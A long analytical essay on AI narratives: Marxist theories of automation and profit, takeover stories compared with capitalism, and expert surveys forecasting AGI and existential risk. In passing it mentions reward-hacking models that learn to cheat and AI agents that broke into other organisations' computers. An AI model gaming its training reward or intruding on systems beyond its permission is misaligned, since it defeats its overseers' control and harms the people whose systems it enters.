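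Defenders of the thesis can call this a disagreement within one tradition. Both sides think that superintelligence is possible and would decide humanity's future, and many people on both sides would welcome a future of enhanced minds spread across the galaxy if they thought it safe. Yudkowsky's career supports this view, since he wanted to hasten the Singularity before he wanted to prevent it. But it also shows that a shared background predicts little about policy. A legislator who knows that someone comes from these circles still can't tell whether that person will support or oppose a ban on training larger models.

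The same distinction applies to the charge that talk of safety is a way to avoid responsibility. This could be true of a company that warns about extinction and keeps building AI, but it makes little sense for people who ask governments to shut down AI development entirely. Globaia, in a summary of the paper for general readers, adds that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to them. That makes the thesis fairer to individuals but harder to test, because nothing a developer says or doesn't say about their beliefs would count against it.

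Gebru and Torres end by recommending that researchers work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety tests, instead of trying to build a system that is supposed to know everything. This recommendation doesn't depend on the genealogy. Engineers can check a program that reads X-rays against diagnoses doctors have confirmed, but nobody can list everything a general system ought to do, let alone test it all. Developers of general models would answer that one system that does a thousand jobs is far cheaper than a thousand separate ones. A defined task can also be harmful, as with the software that picks out Uyghurs.

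## Marxist accounts of AI and capitalism

Land describes capitalism as a process that uses people for a while and then does without them. Marxists describe something similar but want to stop it, and they have a more detailed theory of why it happens. In their account, employers competing for profit buy machines to get ahead of one another, and AI is the latest of those machines. Marxists disagree about whether AI will strengthen capitalism or wreck it. Much of the disagreement goes back to an older question about where profit comes from.

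### Machinery and surplus value

In Marx's theory, profit comes from surplus value. Suppose a cook works eight hours a day, and the goods she buys with a day's wages took four hours to make. Her remaining four hours are surplus labour, and the value she produces in them is surplus value, which her employer keeps.

*Why Machines Don't Create Value* (Wright, 2021) uses a restaurant to explain why Marx thought equipment adds no surplus value. The price of a meal includes the cost of the vegetables and a small part of the cost of the oven, which gradually wears out. Marx called such things constant capital because they only pass on the value they already had. He called wages variable capital because the labour they pay for can add more value than it costs.

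An employer can get more surplus value by making the cook work longer or harder for the same pay. Her employer also gains if better methods elsewhere make her food, clothes and heating cheaper, so that what she consumes takes three hours to produce instead of four. For Marx, this is the main reason machinery is so useful to employers as a class. He also thought employers used machinery to win disputes with workers. In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2025) quotes his remark that one could write a whole history of the inventions made since 1830 solely to give capital weapons against workers' revolts.

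In notebooks from 1857 and 1858, Marx considered what would happen if machines did nearly all the work. In these pages, which later readers named *The Fragment on Machines*, he describes a machine that has taken over the worker's skill and become the virtuoso, "with a soul of its own". Wealth would then depend mostly on science and hardly at all on hours worked. In a passage reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, Marx concluded that labour time would cease to measure wealth and that "production based on exchange value breaks down". Workers would have to take possession of their own surplus labour, and everyone would have more free time.

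People who hope that automation will end capitalism often cite the "Fragment on Machines", notebook pages that Marx never published. Heinrich, in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, argues that Marx had overcome their misconceptions by the time he wrote the first volume of *Capital* (1867). In the notebooks, Marx saw a contradiction in a system that measures wealth by labour time while constantly reducing the labour it needs. In *Capital* he explained that employers do both because they care about the surplus, which cheaper goods can increase by lowering the value of wages. On that view, needing less labour for each item is how capitalism normally grows, not a sign of collapse. *Marx against Marx* also warns against building too much on the fragment, whose main subject is machinery and not the "general intellect", or shared social knowledge, that it is famous for.

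### What automation does to the rate of profit

Marx still believed that automation endangers profit. The third volume of *Capital*, which Friedrich Engels assembled from his drafts and published in 1894, contains his argument that the rate of profit tends to fall as machines replace workers. The rate is the surplus value divided by everything the employer spends:

rate of profit = s / (c + v)

Here s is surplus value, c is the cost of machinery and materials, and v is wages. The first two rows of the table show a simple case of automation, and the other two show ways the rate could recover.

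| Situation | Machinery and materials (c) | Wages (v) | Surplus value (s) | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50/100 = 50% |
| After automation | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10/100 = 10% |
| The same, but workers are paid nothing | 90 | 0 | 20 | 20/90 = 22% |
| The same, but machinery and materials become cheap | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10/20 = 50% |

Every unit of wages brings in one unit of surplus before and after automation. The rate of profit falls because the employer now spends much less on labour, which Marx assumes is the only source of surplus.

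Employers buy the machines because the first to do so makes a larger profit for a time. Suppose the figures are in dollars, and that the old method turned $100 of spending into 100 items that sold for $1.50 each, for a profit of $50. The new machines turn the same $100 into 200 items. The first firm to buy them can undercut everyone at $1.40 and make a profit of $180. Once all its rivals have the machines too, the price falls to 55 cents, because Marx assumes that prices follow the labour the goods require, and each firm makes $10. No firm wanted that result, but a firm that kept the old method would now lose money on every sale.

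Employers can try to recover by cutting wages, but the remaining workers add only 20 in new value, so even if they worked for nothing, the rate would reach only 22 per cent. Cheaper machinery helps much more, as the last row shows. Marx knew about both effects and therefore called his law a tendency. Pasquinelli adds that AI may create new jobs, and with them new surplus value, until its products have saturated the market. He concludes that the formula describes a cycle better than a steady fall.

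In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio, himself a Marxist, proved a theorem that counts against the law. If real wages stay the same and firms adopt only methods that cut their costs at current prices, the general rate of profit won't be lower once prices have adjusted. The example avoids this result because it lets real wages rise. Workers still receive half of the value they add, which buys nearly three times as much as before if they spend it on these goods. Marxist writers on AI do not warn about a future in which profit falls while real wages nearly triple. Some Marxists dispute the theorem, mainly because it values machinery at its new price rather than at the price firms paid.

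A falling rate of profit wouldn't prove that Marx was right about its cause. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* compares him with the economist David Ricardo, who also expected profits to fall but blamed rising wages and saw no connection with automation.

### Whether only living labour creates value

The example assumes that only living labour, the work people are doing now, creates new value. If machines could also create new value, the 90 spent on machinery and materials might also produce a surplus, and profit needn't fall when workers leave.

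Most economists reject the assumption that labour has a special status in creating value. In the standard theory, prices depend on supply and demand, and the owner of a machine earns a return because machines are scarce and an extra one raises output.

Wright defends Marx but states the objection well. He imagines a taxi driver hidden in a box, whom passengers can speak to but can't see. The company then replaces the driver with a robot that does the same work and costs the same as the driver's wages. Nothing changes for the passengers, and the company makes the same profit. If the driver produced that profit, it seems arbitrary to deny that the robot now does.

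Many Marxists answer that value is a relation between people, so a robot can't create it. Wright calls this dogmatic because it restates the theory that the example puts in doubt. He also concedes that critics can measure costs in units other than labour. If producing a barrel of oil uses up less than a barrel, even after counting all the oil used along the way, then oil yields a surplus by the same arithmetic, and the same is true of corn and energy.

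His own defence is that machines generally can't change the level of profit, whereas people can, by working harder or inventing better methods. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) replies that Marx never explained value by human creativity and mocked people who credited labour with a "supernatural creative power".

A more serious problem is that Wright's defence depends on what machines can't yet do. He accepts that engineers could in principle mechanise all human labour. An AI system that found a cheaper way to grow food would raise surplus value just as a human inventor would, so by his own test its work would count.

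The rest of the Marxist account depends less on the labour theory of value than this dispute suggests. If owners can replace workers cheaply, workers lose bargaining power and income whether or not machines create value. An economist who thinks Marx was wrong about profit can still expect AI to make the owners of machines much more powerful, but has no reason to expect that automation alone will destroy profit and bring down capitalism.

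### *Inhuman Power*

In the book *Inhuman Power*, Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019) apply Marx's categories to AI, including machines that don't exist yet. They object to two attitudes on the left. Some writers, such as Astra Taylor, play down automation by pointing to the hidden workers who clean the data and correct the machines' mistakes. Others, including the left accelerationists Srnicek and Williams, are confident that socialists can take over the technology. According to Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, Dyer-Witheford and colleagues agree with Taylor that employers use talk of automation to intimidate workers, but think she underestimates what the machines can do.

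Dyer-Witheford and colleagues' central idea is that AI may become a general condition of production, Marx's phrase for infrastructure that business as a whole depends on, such as railways. They argue that if AI becomes as hard for firms to do without as electricity, rather than optional like a particular robot, the few companies that own it will have power over all the others, and employers will gain "unprecedented independence from labour".

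They also predicted how the owners would behave. Microsoft bought GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in 2018. Khreiche reports that, under the book's framework, the purchase was a bid to control this new infrastructure, though many people saw it as a sign that Microsoft had accepted open-source software. GitHub's 2021 launch of Copilot, an AI programming assistant trained largely on public code from the site, fits their reading well.

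The comparison with electricity supports only part of their case. Electric power became essential to nearly all production, but it didn't make workers superfluous. Firms rearranged their factories and kept hiring. AI would have a different effect only if it replaced mental as well as physical work, across most jobs at once.

Marx used the term "surplus population" for people whom employers no longer need, and thought that their competition for jobs kept down the wages of those still working. In Justie's interview *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, Dyer-Witheford foresees a "slow tsunami" rather than a sudden end of work, with one industry after another shedding workers, usually during a recession. Truck drivers would ride along in convoys that mostly drive themselves, and a shrinking call-centre staff would handle whatever the software couldn't. He thinks the problem may be less joblessness than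 powerlessness, since workers whom a company barely needs can't gain much by striking. Early capitalists drove people off the land and into factories. Dyer-Witheford imagines the reverse, in which capital gradually discards its workers, perhaps over centuries.

*Inhuman Power* asks whether an AGI could count as labour. Marx called machines dead labour, the stored result of past work that living workers must set in motion. Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* applies this to all robots, however sophisticated, and credits Kjøsen with making the same point in an earlier paper. In the book, however, Kjøsen and his co-authors question Marx's assumption that humans are special. They cite research on animals and the 2016 victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol, which they take as a challenge to the belief that only people are creative. They suggest that if AGI arrived,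 humanity might become "outdated hardware" for a capitalism that could run without it.

An AGI might be able to do a worker's job without being a worker in Marx's sense. Marx's wage worker owns her capacity to work and has to sell it by the hour to live. A company-owned AGI sells nothing, so its position is closer to a horse's. Human slaves were in this position too. Plantation owners bought them outright and counted them as capital, and Marxists still disagree about whether they produced surplus value. An AGI that owned itself and had to earn the money for its electricity would fit the definition much better, and an employer could underpay it. Whether an AGI counts as labour might therefore depend on property law as much as on intelligence.

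If AGIs count as labour in Marx's theory, capitalism could continue to make profits without any human workers. If they don't, full automation would eliminate surplus value, a point the economist Ernest Mandel considered the absolute limit of the system. Yet the companies' bank accounts could look the same in both cases, as the taxi company's did after it replaced its driver. An economist who rejects the labour theory of value will see this as a reason to doubt that the question is about profit.

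Dyer-Witheford and colleagues reject left accelerationism because they think capitalists have shaped AI to watch workers, replace them and speed up sales, so a new owner couldn't simply put it to a different use. In his interview with Justie, Dyer-Witheford calls for "not acceleration but refusal", with examples including strikes by gig workers and protests by employees of technology companies. Such refusals are meant to give people time to decide together what AI is for. This criticism of left accelerationism is convincing for a system that times a warehouse worker's every movement, because its whole purpose is to watch workers, but less convincing for a language model, which can write software for a hospital as well as for an advertiser.

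According to the publisher's description of *Inhuman Power*, AI will either make humanity obsolete or turn people into transhumans who work for wages until the heat death of the universe, and only a communist revolution can prevent both. This leaves out intermediate possibilities, such as governments taxing the owners of AI, running some of it publicly, or forbidding certain uses, and unions bargaining over the gains. In *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams*, Villarreal (2023), also a Marxist, points out that past reductions in the working week came from workers' struggles, not new technology. Most of those struggles succeeded without a revolution. Such definite predictions are also hard to reconcile with *Inhuman Power*'s own advice that AI's unknown future capacities should produce "political vertigo".

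### The division of labour inside the machine

Pasquinelli argues that inventors design machines, including AI, by copying the way people have already organised their work. He calls this a labour theory of automation. A manager first divides a job into simple steps and gives each step to a different person. Once a step is simple enough, a machine can take it over.

Computing began with the division of labour. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous tables of logarithms, and he took his method from Adam Smith's account of the division of labour. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and dozens of people who needed to know only addition and subtraction did the sums. The English mathematician Charles Babbage later designed his Difference Engine, a forerunner of the computer, to do those sums. Pasquinelli's *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* attributes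 to Marx the view that labour shapes knowledge, not the other way round.

In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli extends the theory to modern AI. Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who built an early neural network called the Perceptron in the 1950s, adapted statistical methods that other psychologists had used to measure mental abilities. ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures behind much later progress, relied on people paid to do small tasks through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. Chatbots learn from text that millions of people wrote. Pasquinelli concludes that an AI model encodes the division of labour of a whole society, and that its owner collects a kind of rent on knowledge everybody helped to produce.

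The theory also explains why employers choose one machine over another. Pasquinelli cites Andreas Malm's history of British cotton mills, which switched from water to steam in the nineteenth century although steam was not cheaper. Water mills had to be beside rivers, but steam mills could be built in towns full of workers and keep regular hours. If Malm is right, employers don't always choose the technology that produces most cheaply, and their conflict with workers can affect the choice.

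But some AI systems learned very little from human labour. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was given the rules of chess but no human games, and within hours of playing against itself it was stronger than the best existing chess program. People built the system and its chips, but the way it plays doesn't encode how anyone divided up work. As AI systems learn more from trial and error and less from human examples, the theory will explain less of what they can do.

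Pasquinelli sees model collapse as a limit to AI. Models trained on the output of earlier models instead of human writing gradually lose variety and accuracy. He takes this as evidence that automation always depends on fresh human activity, and said in November 2025 that model collapse was making language models increasingly struggle to give consistent output. The effect is real in experiments, but the models' record since then doesn't support his diagnosis. METR found that the tasks models could complete kept getting longer in 2026. Developers can filter their data and train models on problems whose answers a computer can check.

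### The Singularity as commodity fetishism

If AI consists largely of other people's work, it is strange that so many people see it as an independent being. Marx described a similar confusion and called it commodity fetishism. The price of a coat results from the way people organise production and trade, but it seems to belong to the coat, like its weight. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács wrote that in such cases "a relation between people takes on the character of a thing".

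Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* applies this to the Singularity. It starts from a paper by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, who think it is a mistake to treat large language models as agents in the making. They compare the models to libraries and markets, which also connect people who never meet. In this view, somebody who asks a chatbot for advice is indirectly consulting the thousands of people who wrote about the subject. The Singularity narrative leaves those people out and presents the model as a new being that advances on its own.

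The article also tries to explain why one version of the story became dominant. In three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, people were part of the result. Today "the Singularity" nearly always means the other route, in which computers surpass people by themselves. Compact argues that events since 1993 don't explain this, because they brought closer links between people and computers instead. It argues that the computer-only route became dominant because it is the most fetishised, since it hides human activity most completely.

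A simpler explanation is that AI has improved far faster than brain implants or the genetic enhancement of intelligence over the past fifteen years, so people who worry about superhuman intelligence naturally look to AI first. The comparison with a library also fits less well than it used to. It suits a chatbot that answers questions, but not agents like OpenAI's, which broke into other organisations' computers in July 2026.

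Marx didn't think that understanding commodity fetishism would remove its power. A weaver who knows that prices come from human relations still loses her living when the price of cloth collapses. Even if Farrell and Shalizi are right about what a language model is, the model could still be part of a process that nobody controls.

### Competition and the takeover story

The takeover story and the Marxist account both describe people who build something that serves them at first but that they later can't stop. In the takeover story the danger comes from a machine with the wrong goals, whereas in the Marxist account it comes from competition for profit, which no single owner can abandon. A chief executive who refuses to automate will lose business to one who automates, as the firm with the old machinery did in the example.

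The difference matters most for solutions. A superintelligence that always obeyed its owners would solve the problem of takeover, but for a Marxist it might be the worst case, because the owners would no longer need anyone else. Common ownership would change who gives the orders but would not ensure that the machine follows them. If training rewards a model for high scores, it may learn to cheat whether a corporation or a workers' cooperative owns the computers. Villarreal writes that class struggle will decide AI's course, "rather than the hidden inner logic of an alien intelligence". That was a reasonable forecast for 2023's chatbots, but it assumes away the technical problem of getting the machine to follow orders.

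The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared superintelligent AI to capitalism in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, "Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear". Elon Musk had described an AI that was told to pick strawberries and ended up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang remarked that technology companies already behave this way, pursuing growth whatever the damage and trying to destroy every competitor. He argued that people have the insight to step back and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, but that markets don't reward companies for doing so. He suspected that executives imagine superintelligence as ruthless capitalism because they know no other way to operate.

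This is a plausible explanation of why the fear appeals to executives, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. The comparison could even increase the fear. A corporation acts no faster than the people in it, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists and go to prison, and courts can dissolve it. A company run mainly by AI systems would keep the drive for profit but lose many of those restraints.

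The journalist Garrison Lovely made a similar point in a cover story for the socialist magazine *Jacobin* in early 2024. Friends on the left had told him that capitalism was the real misaligned superintelligence, which he didn't find reassuring. Lovely takes the risk of extinction seriously and explains it with a broadly socialist argument. Companies have an enormous incentive to build an obedient AGI, he argues, because it would be the ideal employee, one that never joins a union or draws a wage. If it goes wrong, however, everybody suffers the harm, which makes it what economists call an externality, like pollution. Lovely criticises the left for hardly engaging with the subject. Villarreal, who scorns apocalyptic fantasies, also allows that a machine able to do anything a person can do would force socialists to revise both Marx's theory and their own strategy.

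Academic critics of AI often leave out this economic side. In *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren analysed the vocabulary of 300 articles and found that words about class appeared mostly in a distinct subfield, while words about race and gender were much more widespread. Their search terms included "marx" and "capitalis", so the sample probably overstates how much attention the subject gets.

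Capitalism can't fully explain why dangerous technology gets built, because states without it have built such technology too. The Soviet Union made nuclear and biological weapons without shareholders. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and in 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. Rivalry between states was enough to produce the weapons, and secrecy made the accidents worse. China's government today directs much of the country's AI investment for security and national strength. A Marxist can answer that private companies have led the AI race so far, and that a government weighs stability and public support against growth as a firm doesn't. This gives reason to expect that the race would continue more slowly without capitalism.

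### What the employment figures show

The Marxist account makes claims about jobs that people can begin to check. In his interview with Justie the year after *Inhuman Power* came out, Dyer-Witheford admitted that fears of a sudden end of work didn't fit the fairly robust employment of the time, but he put more emphasis on the longer term.

Better evidence now comes from *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026), which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. It didn't find that AI had displaced workers generally. The pattern looks somewhat like the start of a slow tsunami, because a firm that needs fewer people can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. But something else may have hit the same occupations, such as the higher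 interest rates that led technology companies to cut back after 2022. The gap also doesn't show how many jobs have disappeared altogether, since a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may find it elsewhere.

Automation also has effects that counteract job losses. Pasquinelli summarises an account by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which machines replace some workers but also lower prices, which raises demand, and create tasks that need new skills. Theory alone can't predict which effect will be larger. Two other writers on the left, Aaron Benanav and Jason Smith, doubt that automation is the main problem and attribute the shortage of good jobs to decades of weak profits and investment. If they are right, we couldn't conclude from a bad labour market alone that AI had caused it.

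Programming is one of the occupations most exposed to AI, and even there AI has replaced only part of the work. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, test it and find users who want it.

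The evidence on profit is weaker. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of large firms expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. So most firms don't report even the temporary gain that the first firm made in the example. This may change as they learn to use the technology, and a survey of managers is a crude way to measure its effect on profit.

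A lasting fall in the share of national income that goes to wages would be stronger evidence for the Marxist account if it were concentrated in the industries that use AI most and continued after new jobs had had time to appear. If profits in those industries stayed high while workers' share fell, that would support Dyer-Witheford's fear of powerless workers and count against Marx's law of the falling rate of profit. A fall in profits once every firm had the same AI would give that law some support, though ordinary competition could produce the same result.

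Dyer-Witheford's own forecast is much harder to test, because a process that may take centuries is compatible with almost any employment figures that anyone now alive will see. Falling employment would count as the tsunami arriving, while steady employment could mean that the tsunami is slow or that workers have jobs without power. Marxists have expected capitalism to end for more than 150 years, and like others who are already sure of the outcome, they can always treat another delay as part of the process.

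## How the stories influence expert forecasts

People who tell these stories often cite surveys of experts to support the dates they predict. AI researchers know more than most people about what the technology can do, so their forecasts deserve some weight. But if a story has influenced the researchers, their agreement with it isn't independent evidence for it.

Stories could influence expert surveys in several ways. Someone who believes that machines will soon outthink people is more likely to go into AI research, just as fusion researchers tend to be hopeful about fusion. Survey designers choose which futures to ask about, and a respondent who has never thought about superintelligence may still give a date for its arrival. People who find the subject silly may choose not to take part. Vivid scenarios come to mind more easily, and Tversky and Kahneman found that people tend to overestimate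 the probability of things they can easily recall or imagine.

These influences don't all make forecasts earlier. A researcher who associates superintelligence with *The Terminator* may reject the idea without looking at the argument for it.

### Transformationalists and sceptics

Fisher and Severini sort forecasters into two camps. Transformationalists expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics doubt that it can or will.

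Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil and Altman, think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Bostrom is the main example of a weak transformationalist, because he says the outcome depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible.

Weak sceptics also make long-range forecasts, but they expect slower growth. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used in *The Singularity Is Near*, thinks Kurzweil mistook the middle of an S-curve for an endless exponential. Strong sceptics think nobody can usefully forecast that far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

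Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks. They argue that science can't prove an answer to any of them, so technical expertise can't settle the dispute. This goes too far for the third question, because claims about growth can be checked against events. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent. In the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent.

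When asked in a survey what year machines will match people, a weak sceptic can write "2150", but a strong sceptic thinks no year is a sensible answer. Such surveys therefore tend to miss strong sceptics or record them as people with very late forecasts.

### The suspected circle

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on expert surveys instead of Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments. He concluded from the surveys that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by the middle of the century and that superintelligence might follow soon afterwards. Fisher and Severini suspect that this reasoning is circular. Singularitarian ideas were already widespread in the AI community, so the experts may have based their dates on the same arguments that Bostrom had rejected. If so, the surveys made those arguments look more scientific without adding evidence.

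The way Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller chose their respondents gives some grounds for this suspicion. They surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, and only 31 per cent of the people they invited replied. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the two men had organised. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that people who took the subject seriously might have been more likely to answer.

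Fisher and Severini didn't measure what the respondents had read or believed, but the figures in Bostrom's book allow a partial test. The 72 respondents from conferences on AGI gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers gave 2050, as did the members of a Greek AI association. The difference is in the direction the circle predicts. Yet the groups with the weakest ties to the conferences also gave dates around the middle of the century, so leaving out the conference-goers would barely have changed Bostrom's conclusion. The most-cited researchers might have absorbed the same ideas elsewhere, but showing this would take separate evidence.

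A better test would compare researchers who have similar technical knowledge but different exposure to these stories, or record the same people's forecasts before and after they encountered them. The circle would be more plausible if the exposed researchers gave earlier dates and their short-term forecasts proved too early, and less plausible if forecasts changed mainly when AI systems improved, by about as much whether or not the researchers knew the stories well. Nobody has run the whole test, but later surveys cover parts of it.

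### What researchers predict

AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started in 2014, runs the best-known series of surveys. It was for years a project of the institute that Yudkowsky founded, so it belongs to the community that Fisher and Severini are suspicious of. This connection helps to explain why the surveys ask about human extinction at all, but it doesn't discredit the answers, which come from thousands of researchers at many institutions.

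In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Its main question was when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the combined forecast gave this a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, assuming nothing disrupted scientific progress.

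The group ran its next survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. It emailed 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. After removing people it had invited by mistake, the group analysed 1,580 responses. The date for even odds had moved forward to 2042.

With a response rate of 10 per cent, the researchers who answered may differ from those who did not. In the 2023 survey, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about characteristics the team could look up, but less so about beliefs. Selection could also make the forecast dates too late. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. If those people expect faster progress than academics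 do, including more of them would make the dates earlier.

The history of the forecasts is some evidence that researchers respond more to working systems than to stories about future ones. The forecast date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and about 2060 in the 2022 survey, even though Bostrom's ideas spread widely during those six years. It then moved about 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. But the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction also came out in that period, and some researchers may have responded to the publicity.

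The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a separate panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that its experts disagreed with one another and were individually very uncertain, and that these two factors each accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts. The vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of the AI companies' warnings about imminent superintelligence, so if the industry's narrative influenced the experts, they accepted only part of it.

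The institute questioned the panel again in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median chance of 80 per cent that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If most panellists do come to agree by 2100, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050. People who quote 2050 often leave out that condition. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40 per cent, half of the 80 per cent.

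The institute also asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Their median year was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. Most superforecasters haven't spent a career in AI, so a wish to justify one can't explain their answer. But they read what AI researchers write, so their agreement with the experts isn't fully independent.

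The earliest dates come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and forecast. In July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters gave a median date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", and about 1,900 gave October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second question requires more, including a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. People who forecast AI in their spare time are probably more interested in these stories than the average researcher, but they also update their forecasts more often than the large surveys are repeated.

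| Who answered | When | Event | Date for even odds, or median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 experts surveyed by Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | AI does most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2,778 researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| 1,580 researchers in the next round | December 2024 | The same | 2042 |
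| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |

Published surveys can become part of the narratives that influence expert forecasts. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, its first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Many people who answered later rounds had therefore probably heard the earlier results.

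Language models provide a clearer example of circularity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction. He thinks their answers probably reflect both their training data, which include the published polls, and choices that developers made in training. Citing the models as a second panel of experts would count some of the same opinions twice.

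### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do any of them better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. But the respondents in 2023 gave full automation even odds of being possible by 2116, which is 69 years after their date for high-level machine intelligence. In the next round the date was 2098, and the gap was still 56 years.

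Different participants answered the two questions, so no one had to hold both views. But AI Impacts assigned people at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions. Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

Stories may partly explain the gap between the two dates. "High-level machine intelligence" resembles the takeover story's single machine that can do anything. The word "occupation" makes people think of nurses, plumbers and judges, and of everything that could go wrong if a machine did their work. People may also imagine customers who insist on a human, although the definition concerns only what machines could do. It is unclear which date is more realistic, because a vivid story might make the forecast for machine intelligence too early, or a list of familiar jobs might make the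 forecast for occupations too late.

Forecasts also depend on the form of the question. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which an event has a given probability of happening, and others for the probability that it will happen by a given year. In the 2016 survey, answers to the second form implied later dates, although both forms measure the same belief.

Analysts then have to combine the answers into one forecast. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then aggregate the curves, and that both steps require judgement. The choice of aggregation method can change the result. For example, if three researchers expect AGI in 2030, 2050 and 2150, their median date is 2050, but their average is about 2077 because the most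 sceptical researcher's date makes it later.

A loose definition of AGI can lead researchers to say that it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for, and 22.3 per cent of respondents said that AGI already existed. The poll is too small to be strong evidence, but its respondents and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts could agree completely about today's systems and still give very different dates because their definitions of AGI differ.

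The Forecasting Research Institute at first misdescribed the answers to one of its own survey questions, which had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress. *Introducing LEAP* carries a correction, made after readers pointed out the error. An expected share of votes is easy to confuse with the probability of an outcome. Someone who expects 30 per cent of a jury to vote for conviction may think a conviction is almost impossible.

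The suspected circular influence between the stories and expert forecasts appears smaller than the effect of question wording. In Bostrom's figures, AGI conference-goers gave dates ten years earlier than the most-cited researchers did, while a change in wording in the AI Impacts surveys moved the date by more than fifty years.

### Why experts disagree about existential risk

Estimates of existential risk vary even more than forecast dates do. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave an average chance of 18.3 per cent that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The average is higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. Across the three versions of the question, 26 per cent of researchers put the risk at 25 per cent or more.

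Portfolio cites a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name any concern, and only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main one. This is compatible with the answers above, since a person can think a 10 per cent risk is serious and still worry more about something more likely. But a survey that mentions extinction makes people consider a danger that few of them would have raised themselves.

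The choice of respondents can have an even larger effect. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one in two. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that the sample isn't representative and includes too many people from safety teams.

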